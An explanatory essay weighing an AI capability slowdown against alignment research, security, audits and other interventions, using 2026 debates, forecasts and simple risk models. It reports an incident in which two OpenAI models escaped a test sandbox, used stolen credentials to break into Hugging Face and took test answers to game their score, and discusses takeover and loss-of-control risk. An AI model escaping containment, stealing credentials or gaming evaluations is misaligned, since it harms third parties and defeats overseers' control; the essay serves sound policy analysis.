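# Does slowing AI capability growth matter more than other interventions for avoiding catastrophe?

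## What would it mean to slow AI down, and what is a slowdown being compared with?

Slowing AI down means deliberately reducing how fast the most advanced AI systems become able to do more, and harder, tasks. The idea became central to the AI debate in 2026, when the heads of several leading companies said publicly that they favoured it. Some supporters go further and argue that, of all the things people can change, the speed of development matters most to whether AI ends in catastrophe. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three US state laws on AI safety wrote, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Critics answer that nobody could enforce a slowdown, or that the extra months would help little without better safety research and stronger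 institutions. Much of this disagreement depends on which slowdown people have in mind and what they compare it with.

Slowing AI down here means slowing the growth of its capabilities. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the big AI companies and the maker of the Claude models, gives an example of this growth in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that within four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the code at the big AI companies. Such growth takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Because compute is physical, governments can control it in ways that they cannot control ideas. The United States, for example, restricts sales of the best AI chips to China.

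Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A failure widely cited in the 2026 debate came to light in July. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, and took the answers to the security test they had been given. OpenAI wanted the test to measure the models' skill, but the models pursued the score instead.

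Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. A partial version already exists. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The loop remains partial as long as people still decide which experiments are worth running.

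Catastrophe here means irreversible loss of human control over AI, or harm on a comparable scale. Some of the best-known warnings describe events that come close to this definition but don't clearly meet it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would be a catastrophe only if nobody could ever regain control of the computers.

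### Slower, paused or stopped

The mildest kind of slowdown is a slower rate, in which research continues and models keep improving, but less quickly than they otherwise would. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected statements from people who support the idea, and one of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than that of mid-2026. That is a slowdown only relative to a forecast of runaway growth, such as the one the policy analyst Samuel Hammond offers in the same collection. Hammond expects that once AI does all AI research, a jump in capability that used to take three to six months will come at least every 24 hours. An agreement that limited such jumps to one a month would leave growth three to six times faster than before, but about thirty times slower than Hammond forecasts. Anyone who doubts the forecast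 would not see this as a slowdown, which explains some of the disagreement over "pacing", the word supporters prefer.

A pause stops capability research for a stated time, while an indefinite halt lasts until certain conditions hold. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded something close to a pause from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, on the ground that each had promised to stop if it could not make its models safe. He named no length, so his demand falls somewhere between a pause and an indefinite halt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, proposed an indefinite halt in October 2025. Its statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public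 strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the newsletter. The ban would not end capability growth altogether, because companies could still improve weaker systems.

How much any of these would do depends on who takes part. Capability growth concerns the most advanced systems anywhere, and no single company controls it. If the leading company is three months ahead of its closest rival and stops work for six months, the frontier stops advancing for only about three months, until the rival overtakes it. The same calculation applies to a country acting alone, based on its lead over the next country. This calculation leaves out any influence that stopping has on others. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that influence is large because one laboratory's decision to stop makes it easier for the next to do so.

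Amodei's plan has a step at each of the three scopes. First, Anthropic would unilaterally admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China's. Only the second and third steps are meant to slow progress. The first makes it possible to check whether a company that promises to slow down has done so.

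### The alternatives

People who doubt that a slowdown deserves first place usually have one of five other things in mind.

- Alignment research looks for ways to build models that pursue the intended goals, and for ways to tell whether they do.
- Information security protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and hostile states.
- Outside testing and audits let people who do not work for a company examine its models and practices; the evaluators in Amodei's plan, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports, would have offices, access badges and company laptops.
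- Stronger public institutions give governments the staff and knowledge to act: the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank known as IFP, wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year.
- Defences in society against misuse, such as better protected computer networks and preparation for engineered diseases, reduce the harm that a dangerous model can do once somebody has it.

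None of these five alternatives requires anyone to build AI more slowly, but they compete with a slowdown less than they seem to. IFP proposes a definition of pacing under which companies that cross a danger threshold would move researchers and compute from the riskiest automated research into spreading existing AI and making further automation safer. A slowdown of that kind would partly be a way to give alignment research more people and compute. A slowdown also depends on the alternatives, because it reduces risk very little if nobody does anything useful with the time. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, lists many uses for it, including better methods for seeing what goes on inside a model, practice for independent auditors, and stronger biosecurity. Nearly all of them belong to one of the five alternatives.

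So the useful comparison is between how much the risk would fall if a slowdown were added to the work already under way and how much it would fall if one of the other efforts were expanded instead. It makes little sense to compare a world that has only a slowdown with a world that has only alignment research.

### Two senses of "matters more"

Even then, the question can mean either which option would reduce the risk more if it happened, or where additional money or political effort would do the most good.

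Take two invented numbers. A worldwide slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a large alignment programme would cut it by 2. On the first reading the slowdown wins, five to one. The second reading also needs to know how far effort can change the odds that each thing happens:

gain from the next unit of effort = rise in the chance that the option happens × reduction in risk if it does

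If $100 million of campaigning made the slowdown 1 percentage point more likely, it would reduce the risk by 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 of a point. If the same money made the alignment programme 20 points more likely, it would reduce the risk by 0.20 × 2, or 0.4 of a point, which is four times as much. But because the slowdown would reduce the risk five times as much as the programme, campaigning for it is the better use of the money whenever that raises the slowdown's probability by more than a fifth as much as the same money would raise the programme's. This calculation leaves out the harm that a partly successful slowdown might do, and the likelihood that alignment research is worth more when it has longer to work.

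Keeping the readings apart clears up some arguments. The state lawmakers' claim that only coordinated pacing can prevent a catastrophe is about the effect of a slowdown, while a critic who replies that China would never agree is talking about the odds of one, so both could be right. Under the second reading, the answer also depends on who is acting. The head of a leading AI company can probably shift the odds of a slowdown with one essay and little effort. A machine-learning researcher with a small grant probably cannot, and may do more good through research even if a slowdown would have by far the larger effect.

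### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The first well-known demand for a slowdown was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and Elon Musk was among the signatories. The letter, copied on the Longterm Wiki, also set a standard that would apply well beyond six months, that developers should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The companies kept training. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

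By 2026, AI companies and their employees were calling for ways to slow down. On 4 June, Axios reports, Anthropic became the first leading developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reprinted it in full when it had 1,224 signatures. The signatories warn that capability could soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

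The letter does not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. In terms of the sum above, the letter is an attempt to improve the odds that a later slowdown would work, if one proves necessary. Such a modest request helps explain how many people signed. An early tally by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, found that signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter is good evidence that people who know the technology well are worried about its speed. Because it asks for no slowdown, it is much weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned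 about AI for many years, complained that the wording played down the danger, while IFP pointed out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims.

Calls to slow AI down began in earnest in September. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In his essay of the 12th, Amodei argued that AI's growing part in AI research and the Hugging Face incident had together made a slower pace necessary. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed too. Altman also promised to let outside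 evaluators into OpenAI. It is easy to agree that the pace should fall, though, and none of these statements specified a rate.

The White House was hostile at first. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported on 13 September that President Trump had blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen and told journalists that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day Trump called the fears a hoax. He was making two separate objections: that a slowdown would bring no benefit, because the danger is imaginary, and that it could hurt the US in its race with China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, instead wrote that companies that found their own models frightening should slow down by themselves and "stop pretending" that they needed permission. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks thus accepted a slowdown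 by one company but rejected a coordinated one, although a company acting alone can delay frontier AI only for about as long as its lead lasts.

Beijing's objections were different, and concerned the containment of China more than a slower pace of AI development. Amodei's essay argues for cooperating with China on pacing while continuing to limit the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. The state-run newspaper Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned fearmongering and "vicious competition". Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety would amount to if the United States went on restricting China's access to compute.

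Trump then arranged to meet Amodei and other company leaders at the White House, as Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* reported. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them.

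## Why might the speed of capability growth decide the outcome?

Most people who want AI to advance more slowly worry that developers will build systems too powerful to control before anyone has learned how to control them. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Each new level of capability needs its own safety work, which somebody has to do before developers can safely build and use systems at that level.
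2. Some of this work takes a certain amount of time, however many people or chips a developer assigns to it.
3. AI systems are speeding up AI research, which shortens the time between one level and the next.
4. The speed of capability growth therefore determines how much of the safety work people finish before they need it.

New abilities fairly clearly bring new dangers. A model that cannot use a computer cannot steal credentials, so researchers who had studied only such models would have learned little about how to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

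The argument that speed decides the outcome depends mostly on the claim that some safety work cannot be hurried. If extra researchers and chips could always make up for lost time, a company whose models began to improve twice as fast could stay just as safe by increasing its safety budget. Speed would then make safety more expensive without deciding the outcome.

There are decent reasons to believe at least part of the claim. Researchers cannot study how a model deceives its testers until a model is able to deceive them. To learn whether a new training method makes models more honest, they have to train a model and test it before planning the next experiment, and adding more teams does not shorten that sequence. Investigating incidents also takes time. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, investigated the break-in that Amodei cites. Its report is dated five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident,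 and models kept improving during that time.

### Time against money

An invented formula shows how much depends on whether money can replace time:

safety work done = (yearly budget)^p × years available

The exponent p, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra work a larger yearly budget buys. At p = 0.5, doubling the years doubles the work, while doubling the yearly budget multiplies the work by only about 1.41, the square root of 2. A developer that lost half its time would have to spend four times as much each year to finish the same work.

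| p | Effect on the work of doubling the yearly budget | Budget increase that matches a doubling of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.19 | × 16 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 4 |
| 0.9 | × 1.87 | × 2.16 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 2 |

Nobody has measured p for alignment research. If p is near 1, the case for a slowdown becomes largely a case for spending more on that research, which a rich company may find much easier than persuading its rivals to slow down.

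Even at p = 0.5, the formula favours extra time because it holds the yearly budget fixed, so a programme that runs for twice as long also costs twice as much. If the total budget is fixed instead, doubling the years halves the yearly budget, and the work rises by a factor of only 1.41. The developer would get the same increase by doubling the total budget and keeping the original timetable. At p = 1, spreading the same money over more years does not increase the work.

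The formula also understates the importance of time because it assumes that a large enough budget can fit any amount of work into any period, however short. Real research probably has a minimum duration. Suppose a safety programme takes 24 months, including six months of training runs and human checks that nobody can shorten. If AI systems did the other 18 months of work ten times as fast, the programme would take 7.8 months. Even if they did that work instantly, the programme would take six months. A developer that expects to have a dangerous new model in four months could not finish the programme before then, however much it spent.

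### When AI systems do the safety research

AI companies hope to ease the shortage of time by handing much of the alignment research to AI systems. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers that help very important, because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, but argues that time would still matter. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, though he wrote the essay in his own name. He thinks safe development depends on three factors:

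- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step involves.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer development, or hold it back, when safety requires it.

Before training a stronger model, a developer has to judge whether its present methods would keep that model under control. If they wouldn't, it has to delay training until it has improved them. A developer that can't or won't wait gains very little from knowing that the next step is dangerous. Carlsmith expects the need to check, and possibly wait, to recur at every new level of capability. He warns against imagining one long pause in which researchers solve alignment for good.

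AI systems that do alignment research add to safety progress and enlarge the budget in the formula. If they did the work of a hundred times as many researchers, each year would produce ten times as much safety work at p = 0.5. A developer would have to stretch one year into ten to match that by delay alone. So automated research might well do more than any slowdown that people now discuss.

Using AI systems for safety research also makes each month more valuable. If they make the work ten times as fast, a developer that stops three months early loses ten times as much work as it would have lost with human researchers alone. But the same systems can do capability research. If they also cut the time to the next dangerous level to a tenth, the developer would complete no more safety work before reaching that level than it would have without them. To complete more, it would have to keep the AI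 systems working on safety while holding back their work on capability. Carlsmith points out that anyone designing a slowdown must therefore leave alignment researchers enough compute and access to sufficiently capable models. The AI systems doing the research would also have to be safe, and establishing that would take time.

Carlsmith criticizes people who accept that humanity might, in some realistic scenarios, survive only by restraining AI, but who oppose restraint anyway. In those scenarios, he says, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a good argument for being able to slow down, but it doesn't show how likely the scenarios are, and Carlsmith doesn't conclude that restraint should come before everything else. He disagrees with advocates who would give up technical safety work to campaign for a ban. He also expects the first few years of restraint to be the most valuable,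 because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. If he is right, the formula exaggerates the value of long delays, since it gives the tenth year the same value as the first.

### How quickly the time is shrinking

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and a task's length is METR's estimate of how long a skilled person would need for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), they had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so annual growth rose from slightly under fourfold to roughly tenfold.

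The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the current trend continued, they would reach tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months, compared with more than fifteen at the older rate. People preparing for AI that can do a month's work alone would therefore have about half a year less to do so.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring, because the rate matters more than the level for this argument. The true doubling time could still differ if stronger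 human testers did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

A more serious doubt is whether METR's trend holds for ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the time available is shrinking more slowly than METR's trend suggests.

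Time horizons are only indirect evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR looked for more direct evidence at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In the formula with p = 0.5, a developer moving twice as fast needs four times the yearly safety budget to finish the same work before each new level. It would need 1.7 times the budget at the low end of METR's range and nine times at the high end.

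The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible readings. Still, the evaluators saw that evidence and chose their own headline conclusions. The conclusions surprised them, so it is less likely that they simply found what they expected.

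A general speed-up would do less harm if AI helped safety research as much as it helps capability research, but there are signs that it does not yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as coding, but good safety research often depends on judging which question to ask. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, but designing tests of AI systems is a central part of risk evaluation.

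### Why the same year can be worth more later

The formula's biggest mistake may be that it counts every year equally. Much safety research needs capable AI to study and, increasingly, to help with the work. Suppose a year of research with weak models is worth a tenth as much as a year with models close to the dangerous level, and that at full speed researchers would have four years with the weak models and one with the strong ones. That gives them 0.4 + 1, or 1.4 useful years. An extra year with the weak models would raise the total by 7%, to 1.5, while an extra year with the strong ones would raise it by 71%, to 2.4.

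In his September essay, Amodei judges the pause proposed in 2023 by this standard. He writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A six-month pause at that point would mostly have delayed the useful stage without lengthening it.

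He changed his mind because of AI's growing part in AI research and the Hugging Face incident. He dates the acceleration to around the summer of 2026. He says the agents in the incident acted like a fanatically devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group's success. No one could have studied such behaviour in the models of 2023. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents, so he thinks every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

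The faster AI advances, the less time researchers have to study models before they reach critical levels of capability. Models that misbehave in complicated ways give researchers something to investigate, and Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before that point, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have longer to debate how society should use the technology. Companies would keep training models during that time, but they would take the time to align and safeguard each one.

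This argument is better than the one for the 2023 pause because it includes a use for the extra time. But how much a year or two would achieve is a matter of judgment, and Amodei has an interest in a coordinated slowdown in which, as he says himself, the leading developers would lose no commercial advantage. Waiting until AI systems are strong also adds the risk of living with strong systems, which models of the monthly hazard are meant to capture.

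### How much time would be enough?

In October 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate how valuable different amounts of time would be. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* ranks plans for preventing an AI takeover by how much political will each requires. Plans that require less political will allow less time for safety work.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
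|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government secures a lead and makes a focused effort | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company is willing to spend its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with very little institutional support | Less than under Plan C, and with limited compute |

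Under Plan C, the company would aim to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover was rough. Greenblatt adds a Plan E for a world where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the main task is to create some political will. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

The gap of 68 percentage points rests on one researcher's judgments, and it reflects differences in cooperation and safety effort as well as ten years of extra time. In a Plan A world, governments trust one another enough to cooperate, and companies put serious money and talent into safety. In a Plan E world, hardly anyone is working on the problem, so ten more years of the same neglect would achieve little, because the formula multiplies time by a budget close to zero. The estimates suggest that Greenblatt expects a great deal from a slow world that takes safety seriously,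 but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the slowness.

Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, rather than on winning ten years, and stresses the role of AI companies' leaders and staff. This is consistent with thinking Plan A is by far the safest, if effort does little to make it more likely.

Plan C now looks harder than it did. It needs a leading developer with months to spare, but CA23, a pseudonymous critic, argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic is on course to have less than one month of lead to spend on alignment. AI research has also sped up more than Greenblatt expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic that year was about 2 times.

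The plan that *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises includes a later version of Plan C, in which a company has only a few months to use. Under that plan, the company should accept some risk of losing control at the earlier stages so that it has more time to make the handover to AI safe. Pausing earlier would avoid some danger on the way, but would use up the lead when extra time is less valuable. This is the same reasoning as in the case of weak and strong models.

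Amodei's year or two falls within Plan B's range. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks it is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping to do the safety research. In the November essay Lifland was replying to, Amodei expects that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Both want slower progress, but they disagree about how much safety work remains. If Lifland is right, an extra year or two would leave most of the risk in place, and the United States could not slow down for many years by itself because its lead over China is much shorter.

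### What if alignment is easy, or impossible?

The strongest objection to the argument is that speed may make no difference in the most likely cases. If alignment is easy, developers will finish the necessary work at full speed and a slowdown adds nothing. If no amount of research can make very powerful AI safe, a slowdown only postpones the catastrophe. Speed changes the outcome only if the required work is more than people would finish at full speed but less than they would finish with the extra time.

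Invented probabilities can illustrate the scale. Suppose alignment requires between 1 and 100 units of safety work, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a requirement of 1 to 10 units is as likely as one of 10 to 100. Doubling the work done from 5 units to 10 then raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points, as does doubling it from 20 to 40. With p = 0.5, doubling the time gains those 15 points, while doubling the yearly budget gains 7.5. If there is also a 60% chance that alignment is either trivially easy or impossible, the gains fall to 6 and 3 points.

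Cutting the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points would still be a huge benefit, but it is too small a change to say that speed decides the outcome. The objection also weakens the case for alignment research as much as the case for a slowdown, since extra money lost the same share of its value as extra time did. A critic who thinks alignment is easy or impossible therefore has no reason to prefer alignment research to a slowdown. If alignment is easy, the better alternative is probably something like defence against misuse, which people would need even if every model did exactly what its developers intended.

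If it is impossible, the natural conclusion is to stop. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long warned about AI, compares developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) likens Amodei's September proposal to slowing to about 50 when the driver needs to stop. (He changed the 50 to 85 after Anthropic promised an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research.) The comparison is fair if the driver learns nothing on the way. But slowing down helps if the fog might lift, or if a passenger is using a map to work out where the edge is. Häggström and Amodei disagree about whether alignment research can do the passenger's job.

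Some people who call alignment hopeless mean only that today's researchers cannot do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose view Carlsmith discusses, doubt that even the smartest people alive are smart enough. They would use a long pause to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. On that view, a two-year slowdown is nearly worthless but a thirty-year one might save everyone, so, unlike in the formula, the value of time doesn't rise smoothly with its length.

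Nobody yet knows which of these cases is real, and that is a reason to want some control over speed. Carlsmith's main recommendation is building the capacity now for governments and companies to slow development if stronger evidence shows they need to. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can support that, because building this capacity requires giving up much less than a slowdown would, and it matters most if they are wrong.

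## What does a simple risk model say a slowdown would do?

Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs everyone's exposure to existing AI systems. A count of research years leaves out that exposure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models both effects. It follows one AI developer through the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The only catastrophe it counts is loss of human control during this period.

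### The parts of the model

The developer's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. These shares are illustrative. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same model, cites one frontier company's accounts. At least 73% of that company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55% in the model.

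Capability is a number that rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. How fast it rises depends on compute and on how good the current model is at research:

speed = research productivity of the current model × √(compute used for capability research)

Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed. Compute grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff period, which multiplies the speed by about 2.8. The models also become ten times as productive at research, so progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The developer takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months to cover the second.

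Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. Adding 0.69 to S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the danger from every later model. When a developer uses the usual 5% of its compute for safety, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research cuts the danger from every later model by 8.3%. Extra compute has steeply diminishing returns, and a developer that used all its compute for safety would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because people also learn from studying models in use.

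The danger itself takes the form of a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, since each month of use gives it another chance to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up as capability increases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Asteroids are a state risk because the chance of a collision grows with each year that passes.

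Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula has an exponential because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to H = 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%, slightly less than 12%. A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.386.

### Slowing down without learning anything

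Suppose a small improvement in capability normally takes two months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.03 for the whole improvement. It then adds 2 × 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. If the developer takes four months instead, it adds 4 × 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.07. The total state hazard doubles, while the step hazard stays the same because it is half as large each month for twice as long.

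The same thing happens at every level of capability. If nobody learns anything about safety, then

cumulative hazard = total of (state hazard × months spent) over all levels + total step hazard over all levels

In this model, speed affects only how many months a developer spends at each capability level, so going more slowly at every level raises the risk of catastrophe. Slower progress helps only through what people learn in the extra time.

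In one of Gan's simulations, whether a slowdown reduces risk depends on how productive safety research is. A rule limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and requires 25% for safety, which stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. This would raise the risk from 75% to about 80% if safety research were useless, but would cut it to about 16% at the productivity Gan assumes.

The one exception is a 12-month pause at the very start, which would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything from it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer resumes with four times as much and gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it otherwise would. The wait adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, and the faster crossing reduces it by 0.201. The takeoff period ends only about five months later. This result is weak support for slowing down,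 because all of the benefit comes from speeding up afterwards.

Other economists have used similar reasoning to make a general case for speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study technology as a whole and first assume that the risk of catastrophe at any moment depends only on how advanced technology is. Either some advanced level is safe, in which case faster progress gets humanity through the dangerous levels sooner, or none is, and a catastrophe is certain at any speed. The paper's 2025 version concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

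The argument holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together, and the 2024 version gives a counterexample for when it doesn't. In the counterexample, the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + years)², so protective measures improve with time regardless of technology. If technology grows more slowly than in proportion to 1 + years, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows faster than that, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

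The effect of a slowdown therefore depends a lot on whether safety improves as technology does or at its own pace. Gan's baseline is close to the second case. Capability research becomes 28 times as fast during the takeoff period, while safety research with a constant share of compute doesn't speed up. Developers who expect AI systems to do most of their alignment research would reject that assumption. If they are right, going at full speed is safer than Gan's model implies, although researchers would also learn more from an extra month with strong models.

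### Working through a one-year pause

Gan's main example is a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, after which the developer follows its original path a year late. For simplicity, Gan assumes that compute doesn't grow during the pause, so the developer can't catch up afterwards.

At full speed the cumulative hazard is 1.386. Twelve months of learning at 0.086 a month add 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356, and leaves 0.493. The existing model stays in use during the pause, with a state hazard that starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge accumulates, and this adds 0.018. So

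1.386 × 0.356 + 0.018 = 0.511

and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40%. If the paused year taught nothing, the wait would add 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, and nothing would offset it. The cumulative hazard would be about 1.414 and the risk about 76%.

These figures strongly favour the pause. A year-long pause raises the risk by less than one percentage point if its research achieves nothing, and lowers it by 35 points if the research is useful. To break even, research would have to remove only about 0.17% of later hazard a month, a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. The threshold is so low because the first models in the takeoff period are assumed to be nearly harmless. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the takeoff period to 1.20 at the end, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A constant hazard of 1.20 would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within one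 month. If the paused model's hazard started at 0.02 a month, the wait would add 0.15 to the total hazard instead of 0.018, and the risk after the pause would be 47%.

The drop from 75% to 40% isn't evidence that a pause works, because both numbers are inputs to the model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives them "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty. The 40% is a guess at the risk under a system in which independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is and the government caps the estimated danger, rather than under a pause.

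Gan treated that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause, then calculated that safety research would have to be 8.3% productive a month for the pause to bring the risk down to 40%. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% instead, the same calculation would have given about 3.6%. Nobody has measured safety productivity in this sense, and the calculation gives no independent reason to think it is 8.3%.

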